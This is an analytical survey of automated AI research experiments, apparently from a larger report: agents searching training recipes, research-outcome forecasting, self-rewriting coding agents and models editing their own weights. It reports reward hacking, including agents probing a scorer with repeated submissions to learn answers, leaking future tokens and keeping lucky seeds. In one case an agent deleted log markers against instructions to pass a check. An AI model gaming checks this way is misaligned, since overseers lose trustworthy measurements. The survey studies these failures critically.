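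### Agents with a score to aim at

The same Opus 4.8 model did much better when every attempt received a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users rather than being truthful) in small language models. Each method trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents saw the score and tried again. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

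For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing their own methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and each researcher $150.

Chen and colleagues, who include Anthropic staff, do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The scoring made this a severe handicap. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method brought no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score was zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that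 damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed that check and scored above zero. Some of those ideas may have needed only a small correction, which an agent in the same position could have made on its next attempt.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods differed only by normally distributed random error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, it would be only about one standard deviation too high. The agents did find real improvements, since their leading methods also beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the size of their lead over the researchers is much less certain.

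Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from in thirty runs, which did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such tasks. Human ideas may still have helped, because every run began with a survey of the published literature.

For deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea shared a core method, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. The AI agents tended to converge on whatever approach dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

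Chen and colleagues pushed the agents away from these habits by accepting only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The resulting methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a broader test of behaviour, though, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

In this setting, being able to test many ideas mattered more than starting with good ones. Automated search over executed ideas works the same way. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The personas and tables projects had no such benchmark, and part of the work was deciding what would count as success.

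### Predicting which idea will work

When each test takes weeks, a developer cannot try 150 ideas and has to guess which ones to test. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured how well people and models make such guesses. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with an agent that looked up related papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when given the same papers.

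Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 experts on 45 harder pairs of NLP ideas. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, reached only 60%. The experts took about nine minutes per pair, far less than a researcher would take before committing to months of work, but that may be realistic for someone sorting through a long list of proposals.

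The task could be easier with published pairs of ideas than inside a company. Researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse than the old one, so a model may score well by recognising which method is the one the paper proposed. Wen and colleagues checked that the system did not simply favour newer ideas, longer ideas or famous laboratories, but they say they cannot rule out other shortcuts.

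They also tried it on unpublished ideas from the study in which researchers carried out human and AI proposals, pairing each idea with the baseline it was supposed to beat. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

The later paper *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) finds that small models, which are cheaper to run, match or beat frontier models when given this kind of training, though it does not establish how much they would help someone choosing among new ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to judge ideas by how often other researchers cite the papers based on them. It then uses this model to train a second one, whose ideas were judged to have more potential impact than those from strong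 language models. For a developer, citations are a poor substitute for results, because researchers also cite papers for being early, useful as a comparison or wrong in an interesting way.

General-purpose models are still poor at choosing among their own research proposals. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent NLP papers and had them propose follow-up experiments, predict the results and rank the experiments by value. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three models audited the outcomes. The auditing models judged 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

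The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking whichever experiment the model wrote down first. A model's forecasts were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the registered plans, so working out the proposal apparently gave the model no special insight into whether it would succeed.

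Records of past experiments could improve a model's ranking of untried changes more than switching to a different model or letting the model reason for longer. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests predictions on more than 2,600 experiments, which together used over 171,000 GPU-hours. When a model could draw on earlier results from the same kind of experiment, its ranking improved by 0.27 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the truth. With a fixed number of experiments to run, the best gain it found was 15.8% larger when it had these results, and 11.6% larger when it had results from other kinds of experiment.

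This favours large developers, which have years of unpublished results, including the failures that researchers rarely write up. A developer that lets its AI system consult those records may get much better advice than an outsider who asks the same model the same question.

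## Experiments that carry out AI proposals for training models

A developer with enough computing power can run AI proposals instead of guessing which will work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that does this for language-model training. Several of them worked on the earlier study in which AI ideas lost their lead over human ones once researchers carried them out.

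### From an idea to a score

The system starts with an *implementer*, a program that sends each idea to a language model along with the existing training code. The model writes ten versions of the code change. If a version does not fit the existing code, the implementer sends the error back to the model, which revises the version up to twice. The implementer keeps the first version that fits. A *scheduler* then waits for free GPUs, and a *worker* runs the experiment on them and uploads the results. If the code crashes, the idea gets no score.

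Si and colleagues gave the system two tasks. The pre-training task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with the same 124-million-parameter model. Every run lasted 25 minutes and the score depended on the loss it reached, because runs would have taken very different amounts of time to reach a loss of 3.28.

The post-training task was to improve on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on maths questions. The score was the highest accuracy the model reached on a separate set of questions within a fixed time.

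When Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for their own pre-training ideas, more than 90% of the ideas gave a valid result. But an idea's score also depends on the code. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's post-training ideas, the share that ran fell from 84% to 42%.

Two ideas did badly even though they closely resembled methods that human researchers had recently published. Sonnet proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same question, and one version of this scored 19.2%, far below the unchanged script's 48.0%. Opus proposed blending each token with the two or three preceding tokens before every attention step, but its code failed. An automatic test like this one therefore probably rejects some good proposals.

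### Refining winners and trying new ideas

In the first round of the search, the model proposes a batch of N new ideas. In each later round, it spends a% of the batch on refining past winners and the rest on new ideas:

refinements = ⌊aN/100⌋, new ideas = N − ⌊aN/100⌋

To get refinements, Si and colleagues showed the model earlier ideas that beat the original script and asked for variants that combined their strengths. To get new ideas, they showed it a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. They set the share of refinements at 50% initially and gradually raised it, so the search was broad at first and later concentrated on the best earlier ideas.

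The batch size N was 80 ideas in the pre-training task and 50 in the post-training task. The second pre-training round therefore had 40 ideas of each kind. Ten pre-training rounds produced 800 ideas, which would take about 2,700 GPU-hours if all of them ran for the full 25 minutes on eight GPUs.

Si and colleagues ran the search with Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5 on each task. They then timed the best pre-training script on the public contest's hardware. The table gives the best result for each task.

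| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to a loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in post-training comes from a Stanford graduate course whose students had the same task and time limit. The search's lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, because even with 5,000 test questions, a score of 69% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, and 69.4% was the best score from 500 ideas.

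Tying with the best student in the class is still impressive, and Sonnet did it with a simpler method than GRPO. Sonnet removed GRPO's limit on the size of each update and its correction for answers that came from a slightly older version of the model, then tuned the settings.

People did far better than the search in pre-training. The search made the script 1.8 times faster, while the human record of December 2025 was 17 times faster than the same original script. The contestants had about 19 months and could build on one another's records, whereas the search stopped after ten rounds. However, those records were public, so the models may have learned some of the tricks during their own training. The system also tended to fail at changes that were complicated or needed extra software, which ruled out some of the contestants' methods for saving time.

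In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a dissertation that includes this work, Yang (2026) argues that AI can search more configurations of training methods than researchers can by hand. That may be true, but in pre-training the wider search still missed most of the available speed-up.

### Why the search levelled off

Learning from earlier results helped. Three rounds of search with GPT-5 led to a clearly better pre-training script than 240 ideas that GPT-5 proposed without seeing any results. But only Opus kept improving over the rounds, while GPT-5 and Sonnet levelled off early. Sonnet found its best post-training recipe by the third round and kept returning to the same approach afterwards. The search procedure encourages this repetition because it puts successful past ideas in the prompt and gives them a growing share of each batch.

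Some ideas only tuned settings already in the script, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). These made up 3.7% of Opus's ideas, 5.0% of GPT-5's and 41.1% of Sonnet's in post-training, and 8.7%, 15.4% and 31.3% in pre-training.

Tuning was safer than writing new code. GPT-5's tuning ideas for pre-training reached an average loss of 3.254, about the same as the original script, while its ideas that needed new code averaged a much worse 3.894. But its best result came from new code (3.170, against 3.195 for the best tuning idea). Opus's best results on both tasks also came from new code, while Sonnet's best post-training recipe counted as tuning.

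These categories overlap more than the percentages show. Opus's best pre-training script counted as new code because it widened some layers and added connections between others, but it also set the learning rate to 0.00168 and the warm-up to 173 steps. Sonnet's best script changed two settings after 59.65% of the training run. Values this precise probably suit little beyond one small model and one time limit.

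### Training a model to have better ideas

Si and colleagues also tried to improve the model that proposes the ideas by training Qwen3-30B, an open model, with reinforcement learning. The reward for each idea was its score, or zero if the idea failed to run. In the pre-training task, they tested 128 ideas at each training step, using eight GPUs per idea, or 1,024 in all.

The average idea improved. In post-training, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 steps, counting failed ideas as zero. But the best idea in each batch got no better, and the ideas became more alike. At the start of the pre-training task, 51 of 128 ideas were one of two simple changes: replacing one standard way of rescaling the network's internal values with another, or averaging the weights over recent steps. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model also reasoned for less time before answering, probably because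 ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to crash.

The reward explains most of this. Suppose a simple change always brings a small gain, while each ambitious idea has a 2% chance of a large gain and otherwise fails. A developer that tests 128 different ambitious ideas has about a 92% chance of at least one success, and it needs only one. But the training rewards each idea for its own score, so it pushes the model towards the simple change.

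Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding longer answers, and penalising ideas that resembled previous ones. They saw no clear benefit in the early steps and stopped. Nobody knows yet how to train a model to produce one excellent idea among many failures, which is what a developer who can test ideas quickly would want.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Agents that receive no such training can also converge on the same ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same problem when they train systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion, and both had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

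The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the accuracy of the weak teacher, c is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method. The score is 0 if the new method only brings the strong model up to its teacher's accuracy, and 1 if it works as well as training on correct answers.

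Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared findings and code through a forum.

The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers adjusted existing methods and did not try to invent better ones. The agents also worked far more hours than two people could have in a week. Still, most developers would pay $18,000 for a result like this if it held in other settings.

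Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the strong model or reweighting the data. In a second experiment without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these agents still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. They did badly when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one. They also did badly when they started from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, many of which sounded sensible but did not work.

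### Misleading scores

Si et al. and Wen et al. both ran into reward hacking. In pre-training, a language model predicts every token of a passage at once, and a mask in the attention mechanism hides the tokens that come after each position. If a proposal changes attention in a way that leaks information about later tokens, the model can read off the next token instead of predicting it. Its loss then falls even though it hasn't become better at language.

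This leak of future tokens happened several times while Si and colleagues were developing their system. In response, they ran the model's final test one token at a time, so that no later tokens were available to it. They also froze the test's settings, and in the post-training task they kept the test code in a separate file that the system could not read or change.

The nine agents cheated in more inventive ways. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, but they couldn't see the correct answers. An agent could change its answer to one question, submit again and see whether the score rose. The agents used this method to find the answers to the five questions they were least sure about.

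In a task that required judging whether code was correct, the agents ran the code, which defeated the purpose of learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries involved.

A subtler problem was that agents still sometimes trained the same method with many random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training), kept the luckiest result and built on it. Wen and colleagues say that because agents could make unlimited submissions, the test had in effect become part of the search.

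The agents' results on tasks outside the search are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, both well above the human baselines. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

A score can also mislead without any cheating. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) entered an automated system in a public contest to improve a 30-billion-parameter model at logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same code, which people had checked. One agent reran the original recipe to measure random variation, and each of the others explored a different kind of change. Another agent then read the results and planned the next round. The system could measure its progress with an internal test and the contest's public leaderboard.

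| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents focused on equation puzzles, the weakest area in the internal test. Accuracy on them rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When an agent gave the puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The plan for the fourth round was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score.

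Shi and colleagues call this a discovery by the system because it changed what counted as evidence, which is partly right. The planning agent worked out where the gap between the internal test and the leaderboard came from and what to try next, but its fixed instructions already told it to watch that gap and to trust the leaderboard over the internal test. Without an external score, a system would probably have accepted the 0.93 as accurate.

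The entry's final score of 0.86 ranked eighth among roughly 4,000, and the best human entry scored 0.87. The result comes from a single campaign, and the system used the leaderboard to choose its changes, so the score may slightly overstate the system's performance.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a system that can also rewrite the tools it uses to diagnose a training run. The system beat a human-engineered reinforcement-learning setup by 4.39 points on a software-engineering task.

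### Speeding up code

Changes meant to make a program faster without altering what it does are easier to score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

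Anthropic warns that the 52 is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. In the speedrun, where contestants had already heavily optimised the record script, Aster's new kernels saved less than 2%. A frontier developer's training code is probably closer to the record script than to the code in Anthropic's test. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative than the 52 alone, since both models started from the same code.

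AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this kind of search to many types of programs. A language model edits a program, an automatic evaluator scores the new version, and the search continues from the better versions. Si and colleagues modelled their search partly on it.

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) credit AlphaEvolve with improving data-centre scheduling and FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for computing attention, and with the first improvement in 56 years to Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve's changes usually affect a single function or a short piece of code.

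Developers can adopt a faster kernel or a new scheduling rule more easily than a new training recipe because it is easier to test. A faster kernel should give the same output as the one it replaces, apart from rounding, so a program can compare the two on many inputs. A developer can test a scheduling rule on records of past workloads before using it. A saving of a few percent may be a modest research result, but it recurs every day for a company that runs the same code on thousands of chips.

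### From small models to large ones

In all of these experiments, people set the goal in advance and the agents could get a score automatically. Most used a small model to get that score quickly, and none had the improved model write the next round of proposals. Few tested whether the gains carry over to larger models.

| Proposals | Size in the search | Size in the later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
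| Attention designs (Xu and colleagues) | 20 million parameters | 1.3 billion | All five tested beat the human baseline, by 0.07 to 0.97 points |
| Reinforcement-learning algorithms (Xu and colleagues) | 4 billion | 14 billion | Three of ten were significantly better in every subject |
| Weak-to-strong training (Wen and colleagues) | 4 billion | Claude Sonnet 4 | No measurable gain |
| Training scripts (Si and colleagues) | 124 million and 1.5 billion | None | Unknown |

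The best evidence that gains can carry over comes from ASI-Evolve, Xu and colleagues' system. One of its tasks was to find better designs for linear attention. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation in ordinary attention, which compares every token with every other, but only about doubles it in linear attention. The system started with about 150 notes from 100 papers and had to beat DeltaNet, a human design.

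The system generated 1,350 designs. A checking agent rejected those that broke the rules, for instance by letting the model see future tokens, and the rest were used to train models of about 20 million parameters. The promising designs were then tested at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Of those 105, 6.6% were novel, and the others drew on the notes or on the system's earlier trials.

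Xu and colleagues then trained five of the 105 designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best was 0.97 points ahead of DeltaNet on average, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, another human design. The search had used some of the benchmarks in that average. The five designs averaged 0.77 points above DeltaNet on those benchmarks, but only 0.29 points above it on six benchmarks that the search had not used. A lead that small could be due to chance. The designs might also run more slowly in practice, because the system did not write optimised kernels for them.

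ASI-Evolve's reinforcement-learning algorithms had larger gains. The best one scored 50.96% on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 45.92% for GRPO. Ten algorithms beat GRPO at 4 billion parameters, but only three were significantly better in every subject at 14 billion. If that rate is typical, most algorithms that win in a small test will fall short at the next size up.

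In a third task, ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning pre-training data. During the search, a language model compared 50 documents before and after cleaning and rated the results, so testing the rules did not require training a model. Xu and colleagues then trained models of 3 billion parameters on the original and the cleaned data. The average score over 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17 to 44.13 with the cleaned data.

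Four multiple-choice benchmarks account for almost 90% of this gain. The model trained on the original data scored little better than guessing on all four, so the cleaned data may have helped partly by teaching the model how to handle such questions. Scores fell slightly on several other benchmarks, including HellaSwag.

The only test on a production model failed. Anthropic tried one of the nine agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong about different kinds of example and corrects its labels accordingly. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list it with a score of 0.78, behind another at 0.93, so the test may not have used the agents' best method.

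The method relies on the strong model having fairly clear preferences of its own, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect they could have elicited the preferences better, since they only asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first. They also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. In August 2026, Anthropic still listed further work on production-grade models among its plans.

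A developer can avoid the problem of transfer by searching on the large model itself, as Shi and colleagues did with a model of 30 billion parameters. They estimate that each trial then costs roughly a thousand times as much as one on a model like the speedrun's. The system therefore has to choose its trials much more carefully, and it can't repeat each one to average out chance. The system also completed the whole process on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but Shi and colleagues had no human results at those sizes to compare it with.

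## Experiments in which a system improves itself repeatedly

Unlike the searches for training recipes, some experiments let the improved system propose the next change. A rising score alone cannot show that the system has become better at proposing changes, because it may have improved only at its task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. It tests a rewrite on programming tasks instead of proving that the rewrite helps. The model inside the agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files.

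Each iteration has four steps:

1. A control program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. An agent's chance of being the parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test run and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
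4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, then fifty more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt 200 in all.

The control program keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, including children that score lower than their parents. This mattered because the best agent's line of descent included two drops in score. The agents cannot rewrite the control program.

After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount in model use. The score on Polyglot, a set of shorter tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, so the gain on the full benchmark was almost a third smaller.

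The rest of the gain seems real. When both ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to evolve it. Its new features included viewing a file by line numbers, replacing a single passage, and attempting a task several times before another model picks the best attempt. Repeated attempts use more compute per task, so the first agent would probably have scored higher too with as many attempts.

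Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests that self-improving systems could soon outperform agents designed by hand. Its best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent on SWE-bench but fell short of the best closed-source ones.

To test whether the agents had also become better at rewriting agents, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made every change. The agents it produced improved in the early iterations, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. A plausible reason is that an agent that can replace one line is less likely to break a large program than one that has to rewrite the whole file. However, the two versions soon had different agents to work on, and some agents are easier to improve than others. The comparison therefore shows that letting the rewriter change was useful over the whole run, but not that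 later agents were better rewriters.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a better coding score is better at improving itself, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. This assumption holds well for the third step of an iteration but less well for the second, because each benchmark task describes the problem to be solved, so the agent never has to decide what is worth changing.

Reward hacking occurred here too. In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce how often an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. Their check relied on special markers in the agent's log. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, so it passed the check without solving the problem. The agents worked in isolated environments, and the archive kept each change to their code so that people could inspect it.

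### High-scoring agents with weak descendants

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wang and colleagues keep a branching archive of agents that rewrite their own code. They challenge the assumption that an agent that codes well will also be good at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that an agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of its descendants.

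The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses the next parent agent by how well each candidate's descendants perform, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls clade-level metaproductivity. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and everything descended from it. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 48%. A rule based on an agent's own score would choose A as the next parent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose B.

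This comes closer than a coding score to measuring the ability to improve, but B's descendants might do well either because B makes good changes or because B's code contains a half-finished tool that any competent agent could complete. The reason hardly matters for choosing the next parent, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether progress will speed up, because the tool can be completed only once.

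Zhou and colleagues describe the Mendel Gödel Machine, which combines two lines of descent by comparing how agents from each handled the same task and using the differences to decide what to change. On the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting scaffold gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks the search had not used. In the same study, a scaffold from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, lost 3.4 points on one of those benchmarks, so this selection method does not guarantee gains on tasks outside the search.

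Some systems also change the evaluator. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, agents that write papers or proofs improve together with the AI graders that score them. A fixed set of reference judgments limits how far the graders can drift. When Chen and colleagues excluded the system's own grader from the panel, the evolved proof-writing agent scored 4.03, roughly matching the 4.08 of a human-designed one. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the work as preliminary and says that longer searches are needed to learn how far the approach can go.

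### Models that edit weights

All of these systems leave the underlying model unchanged. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own fine-tuning data, which an ordinary training run uses to change the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues explain that the tuned model's score becomes a reward for writing more effective data. The training therefore targets the ability to make improvements as well as the task.

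In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights directly, without a training run. The team, led from the University of Illinois, gave an open model with 27 billion weights a copy of those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a place to run Python code. The code could overwrite weights but not train the model. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it works.

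In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers hit a limit of 4,096 tokens before finishing, while 96% of the finished answers were correct. It compared its hidden states on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction u. It then edited two weight matrices in an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

Here W is a matrix that produces part of the layer's output, and u uᵀ W is the share of that output along u. The edit therefore weakens by 5% whatever distinguishes unfinished answers from finished ones. With a longer limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

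Fan and colleagues then had their software test each edit once, before the model submitted it, on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. In five of the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew its edit. The other three edits gained 0.5 (not statistically significant), 4.0 and 6.6 points. The best edit raised a single setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that two earlier sessions submitted nothing, and it found no independent replication.

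Each of the eight sessions began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. Fan and colleagues present these results as a model whose accuracy only rises over the sessions, but three unrelated attempts would come in rising order of accuracy by chance one time in six. Testing whether gains accumulate would require the model with the 6.6-point gain to run the next session on itself. Fan and colleagues leave this for future work, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that has edited itself makes better edits.

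This kind of gain also gives little reason to expect better edits. The edited model finishes more of its answers, so it gets credit for mathematics it could probably do already. In one example, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens.

Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The models with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and broke themselves, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that size helped less with the edit itself than with running the experiment, such as measuring before editing and dropping changes that failed. Their conclusion seems right, though it rests on very few sessions per model.

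In another task, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the largest model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model had to find and repair the fault. It found a weight 1,397 times larger than typical for its matrix and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original.

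Changing only the damaged matrix would have brought the copy to 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered its result by 22 points. The diagnosis was good, but such a huge outlier is much easier to find than most causes of failure in an undamaged model.

Two weeks earlier, a group at MIT had a large model edit a small one. According to an article written by the Rio Times's automated newsroom, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights and raised its score on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra traced the small model's endless repetition to one direction in its hidden states and removed that direction from two layers. Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model that rarely repeats itself.

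The gain at MIT was much larger than the one at Illinois, probably because the small model had more to recover. The MIT experiment was also closer to ordinary advice, since one model proposed a change to another and did not itself improve. In both experiments, the edits mostly removed a fault that kept a model from using abilities it already had. A developer would welcome that, but the number of such faults is limited.

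### What a convincing test needs

In an October 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of research preprints for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 90 studies in which researchers tested their own system and described it as recursively self-improving, and recorded the evidence each study gave.

| Evidence | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Results on tasks that played no part in choosing the system | 54 of 90 |
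| A comparison with the same budget | 33 of 90 |
| Independent scores from several rounds | 39 of 90 |
| At least two independently tested runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 |
| Earlier and later versions of the proposer, given the same system to improve and the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better proposer |

An AI system did most of the recording, and it recorded the studies too favorably. A person independently checked 30 of them, and a third reader who settled the disagreements sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the checked studies that claimed recursive self-improvement, only 45% had results on tasks not used for selection, so the 54 in the table is probably too high.

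**Held-out tasks.** A loop can appear to make progress even if all its proposals are useless. Suppose a developer scores the starting system and then N proposals, each with an independent random error, and accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far. If none is really better, the second system scored has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

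1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For the 80 proposals that the Darwin Gödel Machine made, this comes to about four. Its gain of 30 points is far too large to come from this kind of luck, but a gain of two or three points on a small test could. Testing on new tasks removes the part of a gain that is due to this luck.

Results on new tasks can still be misleading if the grader makes the same mistakes as the one that guided the search. In one experiment, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. A system can also pass its tests without achieving its goal. Over 123 rounds, a robot-control system accepted changes that had passed repeated trials, but it never completed its target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the region that counted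 as reaching an object.

A self-improving system uses a lot of compute to propose and test changes, so a fair comparison gives the same amount to a proposer that stays the same, or uses it to draw many answers from the starting system and keep the best. The comparison should also count human work. The robot-control system needed about two human repairs to its software for every change it accepted.

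A good result in one round of self-improvement is weak evidence that the next will go well. In a system for reading heart recordings, the average gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores on three of the benchmarks fell. Another system peaked after two rounds, and its finance score fell from 66.1 to 58.3 in the third. Results also vary by chance from run to run, so a developer needs to repeat the whole loop from the start. This is expensive, and 66 of the 90 studies report a single run or don't give the number of runs.

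**A measure of improving ability.** We cannot establish that the proposer got better even from perfect scores for every generation, because the system it works on changes at the same time. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two systems both score zero, but any proposer would raise one by 0.1 and the other by 0.8. If an early proposer works on the first system and a later one works on the second, the later proposer looks eight times as good, though the two proposers are equally able.

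The remedy is a *swap test*. Let g(s, I) be the average gain when proposer I works on system s with a fixed budget. The later proposer is better at improving s if

g(s, later) > g(s, earlier)

with s and the budget the same on both sides. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would mean giving its first and its best agent identical copies of one agent to rewrite, many times each, and comparing the children on new tasks. The run with a fixed rewriter does not do this, which is why Chen and colleagues count it as weaker evidence.

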